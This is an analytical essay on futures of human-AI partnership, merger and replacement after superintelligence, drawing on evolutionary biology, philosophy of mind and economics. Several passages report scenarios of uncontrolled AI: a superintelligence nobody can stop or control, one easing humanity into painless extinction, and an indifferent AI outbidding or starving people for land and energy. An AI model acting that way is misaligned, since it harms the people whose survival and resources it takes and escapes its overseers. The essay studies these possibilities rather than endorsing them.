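# Human-AI symbiosis, assimilation and replacement after superintelligence, and what preserving human identity would require

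## The proposals and where they came from

A superintelligence is an artificial mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. If people build such minds, humanity could live beside them as a partner (symbiosis), merge into minds that are partly or wholly artificial (assimilation), or lose its place to them (replacement). People have proposed versions of these futures since at least 1960, and for most of that time the choice was speculative. By late 2026, machines were outdoing experts in much of mathematics and software, and what place people could have beside still stronger machines had become a practical question. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (November 2026), six executives, researchers, futurists and philosophers, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, gave their views on this and related questions.

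Four terms recur in the proposals. A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or does both. Uploading means copying or moving a mind from a brain to a computer by reproducing the brain's working structure. A transhuman is a human altered well beyond the present human range, and a posthuman is an altered human, or a descendant of humans, that no longer counts as human in the present sense. Someone whose implant gave them perfect recall of every page they had ever read would be transhuman. An upload that thought a thousand times faster than its original and exchanged memories with other minds would probably be posthuman, though there is no sharp line between the two categories.

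### Partnership

Partnership is the older idea. In 1960, a person who wanted a computer to solve a problem wrote it out, spent a day with a programmer and waited for a turn on the machine. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed coupling people and computers so closely that they could think a problem through together. Licklider, a psychologist by training, took his model from biology. One species of wasp pollinates the fig tree, and the wasp's larva lives and feeds in the tree's ovary, so the tree depends on the insect to reproduce and the insect depends on the tree for food.

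Symbiosis in this sense requires two unlike organisms that both benefit, and Licklider used this requirement to rule out two similar arrangements. A "mechanically extended man" is a single organism with tools that lengthen the arm or sharpen the eye. A "humanly extended machine" results when engineers try to automate everything and fall short. People do the jobs that could not be automated, and are there "more to help than to be helped".

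His evidence that a partnership would be useful came from studying himself. In 1957 he recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. To compare six experiments on the intelligibility of speech, for instance, he spent hours converting their results to a common measure and then saw the answer in seconds. He admitted that this was a sample of one, but it suggested a division of labour. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, judge the results and deal with the rare cases that no one had programmed for. Computers would do the calculating, plotting, searching and simulating in between.

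The partnership depends on people and computers being good at different things, and Licklider did not expect that to last. He was willing to concede "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone", and he reserved goal-setting for people only "at least in the early years". An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. By Licklider's reckoning, that left about five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. So the founding proposal for human-computer partnership describes an interim stage. The fig and the wasp stay together because neither can ever do the other's part, but Licklider expected computers to learn the human part eventually. He left open what would become of the human partner afterwards.

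### Absorption

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He called its arrival the Singularity because he thought every existing model of the future would fail beyond it.

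Vinge took the mechanism from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to arrive in the twentieth century. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge thought there was no hope of meeting that condition, because such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

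Computers were only one of Vinge's four routes to the Singularity. Large networks might "wake up" along with their users, interfaces might become so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain itself. Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification. He thought it was very likely easier than relying on computers alone, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. Some of his suggestions were modest, such as chess tournaments for teams of a human and a computer. Others involved connecting computers directly to the brain. He estimated that a link of 100 bits per second would already help stroke patients, and that one through the optic nerve might carry a million. Adding a fast channel to the existing senses looked far harder, so he suggested experiments on animal embryos, with the hardware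 in place while the brain was still forming.

He had hoped to find that amplification was also safer, but could not. Amplified individuals might form a "rather sinister elite", and they would bring with them an evolved taste for deadly competition that a machine built from scratch might lack. Later writers have sometimes overlooked this doubt, although it came from the man who did most to popularise the idea. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for policy makers, distinguishes the singularity of artificial superintelligence, which most accounts treat as a threat, from a singularity of posthumans who reach the same level by merging with technology, which most accounts treat as a triumph. The distinction clears up a confusion in the debate, but it does not make amplification benign.

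Vinge's best hope was "that humans themselves would become their own successors" and treat those who stayed unaltered kindly. Even this worried him, because a mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would come to resemble a repeating tape loop, while one that grew enough might have little fellow-feeling left for the person it started as. He also expected the new minds to communicate far faster than speech allows, and eventually to copy and merge pieces of themselves. He speculated that the boundary between self and others might then have to depend on the bandwidth of the connection between them.

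Moravec (1988), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in *Mind Children* that machines would equal humans within forty years. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, explained the calculation. The retina sends the brain about a million signals, ten times a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions to work out each one, which makes a billion instructions per second. The whole brain has 1,000 times the retina's neurons and 100,000 times its volume, so he chose a factor between the two, 10,000, and estimated that matching the brain would take ten trillion instructions per second. Computing had been getting a thousand times cheaper every twenty years. At that rate, a supercomputer would reach the figure in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty. The factor of 10,000 is a guess, but a tenfold error would shift the date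 by only about seven years. The riskier assumption was about the software, which he expected to come mainly from robots that learned to see and move before they learned to reason.

Moravec forecast that machines would replace the human species. Once they could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, human culture would no longer need human genes to carry it, and the human race would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He did not mean this as a warning, and he saw a way for individuals to join the machines. He disliked the prospect of a long life spent "staring stupidly at our ultra-intelligent machines" while they explained their discoveries in baby-talk. He thought genetic engineering would produce only a second-rate robot made of protein, and that a brain transplanted into a robot body would keep its old limits. He therefore turned to uploading, and imagined a robot surgeon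 that replaces the brain with a simulation one layer at a time.

Moravec argued that an upload running a thousand times faster would have to rewrite its capacity for boredom and enlarge its memory. It would trade memories and skills with other minds, because theirs would often be better than its own. "In the long run you will remember mostly other people's experiences", he wrote, and he expected the concept of identity to lose its present meaning as fragments of minds combined and separated. The process ends in a single civilisation that has absorbed all the life of the solar system. Moravec had set out to find a way for "you and I, personally" to share in the machine future, but by the end of the process he describes, it is hard to identify who is sharing in it.

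Leithauser (1989) made two lasting objections in *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review of Moravec's book for *The New Yorker*. The first was that Moravec assumed a mind is a kind of machine that other machinery can duplicate, and most of his projections fail if that is wrong. The second was that, even if Moravec was right, mortality may shape human life so thoroughly that a deathless human is no longer a human being, in which case the species would be gone even though individuals lived forever.

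In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) gave absorption a timetable. He divided the history of the universe into six stages of information processing, the fifth of which is the merger of human intelligence with technology. He promised a world "that is still human but that transcends our biological roots", then said it would have no distinction between human and machine. The human trait that would remain was the habit of reaching beyond present limits. This is a weak criterion, because a machine with no human past could also meet it.

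Nineteen years later, in *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil kept to his dates. By 2029 a machine would pass a strict version of the Turing test, in which it must be indistinguishable from a person in written conversation. In the 2030s people would connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the outer sheet of the brain, to computers in the cloud, and by 2045 they would have extended their minds many millions of times over. AI would then be "an extension of ourselves" rather than a competitor. He still stood by the forecast in September 2026, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*. By then Altman and Elon Musk had both argued for merging with the machines as a way to keep up with them.

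The chief evidence in Kurzweil's 2024 book is the falling price of computing. A dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, and the price had fallen faster than Moravec assumed. This is good evidence that powerful machines will be cheap, but much weaker evidence that they will be linked to the brain, which also depends on surgery and nanotechnology. Kurzweil expects that by the time the link exists, the nonbiological parts of the mind will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological parts. The brain would then supply less than 0.1 per cent of the whole, so the claim that the rest is an extension of the person needs an argument.

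### Two maps of outcomes

Other writers have set out a range of possible outcomes without advocating one. The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve in his book *Life 3.0*, and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each in a line or two. In the egalitarian utopia, humans live in peace with cyborgs and uploads as full members of a society that has abolished property and guarantees everyone an income. In the protector god scenario, humans depend on a nearly omnipotent AI that looks after their happiness but hides so well that many doubt it exists. In the zookeeper scenario, humans know they are dependent and lament their fate. In the descendants scenario, AIs replace humanity but allow it a graceful exit, and people regard the machines as parents regard a child who has outdone them.

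Conn lists no superintelligence among the inhabitants of the egalitarian utopia. According to a summary of the book from Innovation Vista, this is because nobody in that world has an incentive to build one. Humans do live alongside superintelligences, as parties in their own right, in Tegmark's libertarian utopia, where property rights maintain peace between them.

In 2023 the Japanese AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa drew a flowchart that leads to five worlds. He assumed that a society of superintelligences could eventually maintain its own hardware and do without people. His first three questions are whether humans can build a superintelligence, whether they can stop the race to build it, and whether they can keep it under control. If they cannot build it, or can stop or control it, something like the status quo continues and people remain in charge of their affairs, provided humanity also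 survives other dangers, from pandemics to nuclear war. If humans can build it but can neither stop nor control it, the superintelligence makes the remaining choices. The result is disaster if it has no goodwill towards life on Earth. If it does, it may protect life indefinitely, including humans, who would depend on it.

The superintelligence may also conclude that to live is to suffer and that it would be kinder to have fewer living things. It would then discourage births and ease humanity into a painless extinction. Two of Yamakawa's worlds without people result from these good intentions. In one, the superintelligence continues alone, and in the other it shuts itself down too.

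Merging plays little part in either Tegmark's or Yamakawa's classification of futures. Tegmark included cyborgs and uploads in scenarios defined by other features, and Yamakawa gave merged beings no scenario of their own. Both sorted futures largely by who is in charge and whether humans still exist, and those questions are hard to answer for a being that is part human and part machine.

Several questions therefore remain open. Where does a close partnership end and absorption begin? Would a superintelligence have any reason to keep human partners once it could manage without them, and could its makers build it to count people as part of itself? Might a partnership turn into absorption without anyone choosing it? If people merged with machines to keep up, would they succeed, and would they still be the same people afterwards? Something would have to survive the merger for them to be the same,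 and nobody has agreed on what. The same problem arises for humanity as a whole, whose successors might be its heirs or might merely replace it. A further question is what would make their future worth having.

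## How symbiosis, assimilation and replacement differ

Licklider's fig tree and wasp both benefit from living together, and most people who speak of human-AI symbiosis mean a relationship like this. Biologists use the word more broadly, for any close and lasting association between different species, and classify these associations by who gains and who loses. In mutualism, both species benefit. In commensalism, one benefits and the other is unaffected, as when a bird nests in a tree. In parasitism, one benefits and the other is harmed. Rachael Brown, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and a colleague gave the head louse as an example in an article for ScienceAlert. It lives only on human blood, soon dies without a human scalp, and makes its host itch while providing no benefit.

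All three kinds of symbiosis could exist between people and machines. Mutualism would require an exchange like the one in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026), where people rely on AI for memory, prediction and coordination, and AI relies on people for data, energy, maintenance and legal permission to operate. In a commensal future, people might live off the by-products of a machine economy that would run just as well without them, as sparrows live off a city. A parasitic machine would take something from people, such as their attention, and leave them worse off.

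According to ANU's *Smartphones the parasite of the modern era*, Brown argues that smartphones began by helping their owners, but some apps now serve their makers and advertisers more than their users. If she is right, a person's relationship with a device can change from helpful to parasitic even if they keep the same device.

Whether people benefit from AI depends on what their position is compared with. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, follows biologists in comparing each party's position with what it would be without the other. For people, that means life before AI. A machine would not exist without people to build it, so Mohseni compares it with what it could produce with all the resources and no human help. The comparison matters because it is easy to mistake need for benefit. Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of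 Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, point out that two species can become unable to live apart while one or both do no better, or even worse, than before they met. Biologists sometimes call this addictive symbiosis. Similarly, people's inability to manage without AI would not show that it had made them better off.

Symbiosis between humans and AI is a lasting, close association in which the two remain distinct. Without a qualifier, the word means the kind that benefits both. Assimilation makes humans parts of a larger mind or system, whether or not they keep their identity. Replacement is a future in which other minds take humanity's place and either no human person or nothing that matters about humanity survives in them. Asking who benefits makes sense only while humans and AI remain distinct, as every kind of symbiosis requires.

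### When two become one

Most living individuals are made of parts whose ancestors lived alone. Genes joined into chromosomes, and single cells into animals. Evolutionary biologists have therefore had to work out when several things count as one individual. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, uses natural selection as the test. A population evolves by natural selection if its members vary, some of that variation affects how many offspring they leave, and the offspring resemble their parents. Two parties have become one individual when pairs of them meet all three conditions as units.

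A honeybee colony meets these conditions because colonies differ, produce daughter colonies and pass on their traits through the queen. Rainey argues that human societies do not meet them. One society may expand at another's expense, as grey squirrels displaced red ones in parts of Britain, but societies do not produce daughter societies that resemble them.

Rainey, who studies microbial populations at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, reports an experiment in which an outside rule gave pairs of bacterial strains these properties. Researchers filled 60 wells of a plastic plate with equal numbers of two strains that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. An even mixture looks yellow. Every 48 hours the researchers discarded half of the communities and used each survivor to seed two new wells. When they picked the survivors at random, the green strain, which grows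 faster, had taken over after 35 rounds. When they kept the yellowest communities, the mixture lasted. The strains had no tie to each other at the start, but the rule about which wells to copy made the mixtures evolve as units. Rainey calls such a rule a scaffold. He expects continued selection to favour strains that keep the mixture steady by themselves, eventually making the scaffold unnecessary, but this prediction rests on theory, not on the experiment.

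Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, applies the test to three ways in which people and AI might join. He begins with AI that persists without reproducing, which he and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg had described in a 2025 opinion piece in *PNAS*. Their piece, as quoted in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025), describes this AI as "diffuse in structure, nonreplicating, yet unified in function", advising people and mediating between them throughout society. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) says that people might provide the combined system's reproduction and energy while AI served as its informational hub.

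Today's language models broadly fit the description. Developers retrain and update them, and each version can keep what earlier ones gained. But the model has no offspring, and neither does the combination of the model and its users. People still reproduce independently of the AI. It affects which of them do well, much as the researchers' rule affected which bacteria did well, so Rainey treats it as a scaffold rather than part of a new individual. He allows for a borderline case in which institutions let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system. The 2025 piece went further, arguing that humans and AI could come to function as one individual "as interdependencies grow", but growing interdependence is not enough to pass the test.

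Rainey next considers AI that reproduces. AI systems that copied themselves with variation would be evolving lineages in their own right. If they paired with people so reliably that the pairs themselves left descendants, selection could act on the pairs, and the pairs would pass the test. The complex cell arose this way from two lineages that had each reproduced alone. In any such union, either lineage may do better by multiplying in ways that harm its partner, so something has to restrain both.

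Rainey thinks AI that children inherit from their parents is the clearest candidate. A society could arrange this without altering the human germline, by requiring everyone to have an AI device and requiring parents to have its contents copied to a new device for each child. Human-AI pairs would then vary and have offspring, and each child's AI would resemble the parents' AI. Parents already hand down phones with their apps and subscriptions on them. A beaver's dam is different because it is part of the surroundings. It can outlast the beaver, but young beavers don't each inherit a particular dam as part of what they are. Rainey also considers hammers, which people improve, hand down and come to depend on. He thinks AI differs because it can learn from its user and respond at once, which lets the two adapt to each other quickly.

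In 2023 he called the arrangement "a relatively trivial matter", but heredity may be harder to secure than that. Many parents will want their child to have the newest model, not a descendant of the one they used, so the child may inherit only a file of memories and settings. The pair would pass on its traits only to the extent that the file mattered more than the model.

Passing the test would not make the partnership a good one, either. In Lynch and colleagues' model, a symbiont has a trait *s*, which is positive if it provides for its host and negative if it takes from it. The trait multiplies the host's fitness by *e*<sup>α*s*</sup> and the symbiont's own by *e*<sup>−β*s*</sup>, where the positive numbers α and β set how strongly the trait affects each. Exploitative symbionts therefore outcompete generous ones within a host, while hosts with generous symbionts outcompete other hosts. Symbionts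 usually evolved to exploit their hosts, especially where each host held many symbionts or where symbionts could move between hosts. Strict inheritance of symbionts from parent to offspring could align the interests of host and symbiont, though not in small host populations. The model concerns microbes, but the reasoning seems to apply to any partner that can multiply without its host having children, such as an AI that a company distributes to millions of users.

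### The mitochondrion

Perhaps two billion years ago, a bacterium began living inside another microbe, an archaeon. Its descendants are the mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in nearly every complex cell. Biologists disagree about how the association began. *Organellar Evolution* treats the bacterium as an invading parasite to which the host slowly adapted. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* (Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues, 2019) argues that many microbial partnerships began with the host exploiting its guest.

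Lynch and colleagues describe two exchanges that then made the union permanent. Energy production moved from the host's outer membrane to the bacterium, and genes moved from the bacterium to the host's nucleus, after which neither could live without the other.

When an archaeon and a bacterium merged to form the first complex cells, the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell. The bacterium became the mitochondrion, lost most of its genome and came under the control of the nucleus. Rainey concludes that starting such a union gives a partner no claim to control it. If selection came to act on humans and AI as a unit, control would go to whichever was better placed to coordinate the whole, even though humans had built the AI. Humans could end up like the mitochondrion, with "an essential but subordinate role".

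The history of the cell supports only some of this. It shows that the partners in a lasting union can be very unequal. It does not clearly show an initiator losing control, because if the archaeon took the bacterium in, the initiator kept control. The conclusion rests on the general point that selection acting on a whole does not favor a part because of its ancestry. That point is sound, but it applies only if a composite individual forms. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) makes clear that Rainey is setting out conditions, not predicting that humans and AI will meet them.

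Hochberg was less worried about the prospect. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's account, he calls it "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because earlier transitions also reduced the parts' autonomy and produced more complex and stable forms of life. But that stability belonged to the new whole, so a person about to become a part would have reason to ask whether the parts benefited too.

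### Is natural selection too slow to matter?

The researchers put their bacteria through 35 rounds of selection in ten weeks. Thirty-five human generations take about 900 years, while AI developers release new models every few months. A superintelligence would probably do whatever it was going to do about humanity's place before the second generation of inherited assistants matured. This objection is very hard to answer for AI that passes from parent to child.

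Rainey's reply concerns businesses instead of families. Businesses vary and compete, but they do not ordinarily reproduce. *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, a preliminary theoretical analysis by Schönfeldt, argues that this is because training people and transferring an organisation's structure takes too many resources. AI agents could greatly reduce the resources needed. If they held a firm's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions, an owner could copy them to a new site, hire people to work with them, and create a daughter firm that resembled its parent. Market competition would favour the combinations of business and AI that produced such copies most reliably. A generation would last only as long as it takes to open a branch. Rainey expects firms of this kind to select, train and keep people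 according to how well they comply with the AI's routines.

This deals with the problem of speed, but it weakens the claim that the people would become part of a new individual. The daughter firm inherits the AI and the routines, but it recruits its staff from outside, more the way a cell takes in food than the way it inherits its mitochondria. The staff can resign, work elsewhere and raise children who have nothing to do with the firm. Selection among firms could change how people behave within a few years, but they would not become parts of the evolving firm in the full sense while they could still leave.

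### A mind can grow without a new individual

Philosophers have a different test for when a tool becomes part of someone. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who always carries a notebook of things he needs to remember. To visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, while Inga, whose memory is sound, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, and part of his mind lies outside his head. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) summarises their criteria as emphasising that the aid must be reliably available and that the user must automatically accept what it contains.

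Otto and his notebook leave no offspring as a pair, and nobody would say that buying it created a new creature. If Clark and Chalmers are right, Otto's mind includes the notebook, but there is still only Otto. Shi makes the general point that a system can pass either the biological or the cognitive test without passing the other. Many biological collectives evolve as units without forming a mind, and a person and a machine could think as one without forming a new unit of selection.

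Shi's standard for full integration is stricter than Clark and Chalmers's. It requires the person and the AI to keep a shared record of events over time, and each must be able to revise what the other holds. The record must also inform many kinds of thinking while remaining governed by the person's goals and corrections. By this standard, AI that organises and retrieves information for people is common, but nobody has established a case of full integration.

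*Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (Hu-Bolz and Stovold, 2025) uses another sense of "individual", based on how much information is shared and carried forward over time. It models a user, a chatbot and the user's surroundings as players in a game. By its measure, the simulated user and chatbot could form a single individual, again with no offspring. But asking the chatbot takes less effort than finding out for oneself, so the user could ask more often and get worse at finding out, which would make asking even more attractive. The chatbot would keep gaining information while the user lost the ability to cope without it. The paper calls this relationship parasitic. The simulation is too simple to show that real users are in this position, since in its basic form the user's knowledge, the chatbot and the surroundings each have only two possible states.

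Brown, too, offers parasitism as an alternative to the idea that phones extend the mind, according to RNZ's *Are smartphones extensions of our mind?* (2025). The same phone may be both a parasite and an extension of the mind. Otto's notebook serves only Otto. If a company could rewrite it overnight to suit its advertisers, the notebook would still be reliably available and Otto would still trust it without checking. It would still meet the criteria for being part of his mind, and his trust would make him easy to exploit.

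### Four questions

Four questions, taken together, distinguish symbiosis, assimilation and replacement better than either the evolutionary or the philosophical test does alone. The first is whether the parties can separate and live. The second is whose ends the whole serves. The third is whether there is still a human subject, meaning someone who has experiences and can call them their own. The fourth is whether the parts share one fate, so that they last, reproduce or perish together. Any one of these questions alone would mislead. For example, a patient on dialysis cannot live without the machine but is not part of it, and strangers in a lifeboat share a fate without becoming one being.

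If people and AI can separate and have different fates, their relationship is either symbiosis or tool use, and asking whose ends it serves helps to show which. If people cannot leave the combined system, and they share its fate and serve its ends, it has assimilated them. If no human subject remains, the process has replaced the people, however much of their data it has kept.

| Case | Can they separate and live? | Whose ends? | A human subject? | One fate? |
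|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralysed person with an implant | The person can | The person's | Yes | No |
| Lichen | The alga often can, the fungus seldom | Disputed | Does not apply | Partly |
| Person whose assistant makes every decision | Yes, at least in body | Depends on the assistant | Yes, but perhaps a passive one | No |
| Well-kept pet, with a human in its place | The keeper can, the pet perhaps not | Mainly the keeper's | Yes | No |
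| Upload joined to a group mind | Probably not | The group's | Unknown | Yes |

A paralysed person who moves a cursor through a brain-computer interface may depend on it heavily, but they choose where the cursor goes, and a surgeon can remove the implant. The implant extends the person, as machines do in Licklider's "mechanically extended man" and as the notebook does for Otto. Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) class future brain-computer interfaces as "integrated hybrids" in *Cognition spaces*, because perception and decision-making run across the brain and the machine. They think a person can remain in control of such a hybrid by monitoring and correcting it. A device's closeness to the brain is therefore a poor guide to whether it assimilates the person. It would be more worrying if the implant's software began to choose the goal as well as the movement.

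A lichen is a fungus living with algae or photosynthetic bacteria. The fungus shelters its partner and takes sugar from it, and biologists disagree about whether the partner benefits. Some lichens shed fragments that contain both partners, so the two spread together. In others, the fungus releases spores that need a new partner, so the partnership has to form again in each generation. Organisms can therefore look like a single organism and share one name even when their survival and reproduction are only partly tied together.

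A person whose AI assistant makes every decision may be closer to assimilation than a person with an implant, even though the first has had no surgery and could switch the assistant off at any time. If the assistant pursues aims that the person still holds and could revise, the relationship is an unequal symbiosis. If it pursues its maker's aims at the person's expense, the symbiosis is parasitic. If the person no longer forms any aims, they have in effect become a component of a system that runs on someone else's aims, although the assistant would keep running after the person died.

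Solé and colleagues describe a related failure, the humanbot, in which a person and an AI are tightly coupled but the person has weak control, so their exchanges amplify errors and delusions instead of correcting them. They stress that this can happen to highly able people. *Rise of the humanbot* (Solé, 2017) had used the name earlier for a robot and a person, perhaps one with failing memory, whose shared memories become so tangled that the two might no longer be separate.

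A relationship can be mutualistic without being equal, as it is between a well-kept pet and its owner. *Domestication via the commensal pathway in a fish-invertebrate mutualism* treats domestication as a special form of mutualism, in which one species gives another prolonged support in return for a predictable resource or service. The keeper also gains much control over how the other party lives and breeds. Humans in this position, like those in Tegmark's zookeeper scenario, might be healthier and safer than people are now. They would still be in a symbiosis, because they would remain a distinct party. But their keeper would not need them, though they might need it, and how well they lived would depend on how much weight the keeper gave their welfare.

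An uploaded mind is the hardest case to classify. Once it had traded memories with other minds, as Moravec imagined, it might be impossible to separate the original person from the group. The group would set the upload's aims, and the upload would end when the group did. All of this points to assimilation, but it doesn't settle whether the person survives. She would have been assimilated if the group's life continued her own, but replaced if the group only stored her memories, as a library stores a dead woman's diaries. If everyone were replaced this way, humanity would be too, unless something that matters about humanity can outlast all of its people.

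## Why a superintelligence might keep human partners

A superintelligence that cared nothing for people might still keep them as partners if it benefited from the partnership. For the partnership to last, both sides would have to benefit, and the superintelligence would need to have no easier way to get its benefit without people. It would also have to know this, and to lose more than it gained by breaking the arrangement.

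Mohseni collects several popular versions of this argument. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that people keep their bargaining power as long as they remain indispensable. Altman expects people's care for other people to give humans a lasting advantage over machines. This preference for human company may explain why people would keep hiring one another, but an indifferent machine would not share it.

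### Gains from trade

People and a superintelligence could both gain from a partnership even if people were not the best at anything. In 1817 the economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both profit from trade even if one of them makes everything more efficiently. The gains depend on how much of one good each country must give up to make another. A party has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less to make it than the other party would.

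Suppose a machine can produce 1,000 units of research or 100 units of care in an hour, and a human can produce one unit of either. The machine is far better at both, but it must give up ten units of research to produce a unit of care, while the human gives up only one. If the human provides a unit of care in exchange for five units of the machine's research, the human ends up with five units of research instead of one, and the machine gives up five instead of ten. Any exchange rate between one and ten units of research per unit of care leaves both better off.

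The example leaves out the resources needed to keep the human alive. An hour of human care saves the machine a hundredth of an hour, or 36 seconds, before subtracting anything it pays the human. If the food, land and energy that sustain a person for an hour could run the machine for more than 36 seconds, the machine would gain more by taking them and providing the care itself. A person's food supplies roughly 100 watts. An hour's worth of that energy could run a 1,000-watt machine for six minutes, ten times the break-even point, and solar panels on the farmland would yield much more energy than the crops.

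Comparative advantage shows that a superintelligence gains more by trading with people than by ignoring them, but not that it gains more by trading than by taking the resources they live on. The economics writer Noah Smith uses comparative advantage to argue that people may keep well-paid jobs. But he grants, as Mohseni reports, that if energy can be turned into computing, it could be advantageous to starve people to make more AI. Machines could do this without violence by outbidding people for land and energy.

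### What human work would be worth

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) worked out what would happen to wages if computers could do every kind of work at some finite cost and computing power grew without limit. The paper divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, must expand for the economy to keep growing, or its price rises without bound. Supplementary work, which might include hospitality, crafts and live performance, doesn't have to expand for the economy to grow.

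Machines would end up working in every bottleneck, so Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage does not reserve any of them for people. Suppose machines did all the science and people produced all the energy. Science would expand with the supply of computing, but the number of workers would limit energy production. Growth would stall, so it would make sense to use computing to produce energy too. The same reasoning applies to every other bottleneck. This is consistent with Ricardo's principle, which does not require both of two trading countries to specialise. If one is large enough, it makes both goods and sets their relative price.

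People could still work alongside the machines, and their wages would not fall to zero. In bottleneck work, a wage settles at *A* × *C*, where *C* is the computing needed to replicate the worker's labour and *A* is the output per unit of computing. Workers in supplementary jobs that are not automated earn less than this, because otherwise automating those jobs would be profitable. Wages therefore stop rising with the economy, and labour's share of income tends to zero.

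By Restrepo's figures, a human brain performs at most 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, so the upper limit for all human brains together is just under 10<sup>28</sup>. That is millions of times the 10<sup>21</sup> he gives for all of today's computers, but a negligible fraction of the 10<sup>54</sup> he cites as possible in the long run.

Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before. Workers could withdraw to a zone without advanced AI and produce what they used to. A competitive economy uses workers where they add most, so they must earn at least that much by staying. He points out that the proof fails if land or other resources are scarce, because the zone would have to compete for them with the machine economy. He thinks the damage would be limited, because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy and people would collect rent on whatever they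 owned. This depends on the machines respecting human ownership, which is part of what the argument for partnership was meant to explain.

Other economists have looked for work that machines would never take over. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) argue that wages may rise forever if there is always enough work too complex to automate, but collapse if the complexity of human tasks has a limit and machines reach it. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that human labour still has a role in an economy with unlimited computing if at least one essential physical task can never be automated at any cost. This is a strong assumption, because the human body is itself a physical system that does the task, and it is hard to see why no other system ever could.

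*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) answers Restrepo directly, arguing that verification will become scarce as automation gets cheap, so people will still be needed to check the machines' work, decide what it is for and bear the liability. Machines already do some of this checking, as when software such as Lean confirms that a formal mathematical proof is valid without anybody reading it. Checking whether work serves human purposes is harder to hand over to machines, because people are the authority on what they want. But only someone who cares about human purposes would pay for that checking, so it gives a superintelligence indifferent to those purposes no reason to keep people.

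### What human partners have added so far

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). When people had outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI had outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

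The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so they are a poor guide to the size of the effect with current systems. The pattern is more informative, because as machines overtake people at more tasks, more tasks move into the group where human involvement lowered performance. The people in those experiments may still have known something useful but overruled the machine at the wrong moments, in which case better-designed teams could recover part of the loss.

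In computer-assisted chess, the human partner clearly mattered for perhaps fifteen years, which is how long Licklider had guessed human-computer partnership in general would last. Vinge suggested mixed contests in 1993, and in 1998 Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players consulted computers. In 2005, two amateurs with three computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Their skill was knowing which program to trust in which position. Chess programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one usually makes the move worse.

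At a Tokyo meeting in July 2025, the AI researcher Hitoshi Matsubara offered shogi, or Japanese chess, as a model of symbiosis. According to *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, he pointed out that professionals now train with programs they cannot beat, and that the champion Sota Fujii, who trains on a computer he built himself, has brought the game more attention than ever. Matsubara added that the programs still learn from human games, though programs can learn without them. The Go program AlphaGo learned partly from human games before it beat a world champion in 2016, but a year later it was surpassed by a successor that learned only by playing against itself.

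### When the machine can manage alone

Suppose an AI could produce a fraction *θ* of its full output without people, so that their cooperation adds the remaining 1 − *θ*. Suppose also that people need a share *x* of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. Mohseni argues that if people cannot threaten the AI and it does not care about them, it will leave them that share only if 1 − *θ* is greater than *x*.

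AI could help to meet this condition by making resources more productive in human hands. With the welfare function that Mohseni uses for calculations, a twentyfold gain in productivity means that people need only 5 per cent of the resources. A bargain is then possible if their cooperation accounts for 10 per cent of the AI's output, but not if it accounts for 3 per cent. Comparative advantage guarantees only that people add something, which may be less than it takes to support them.

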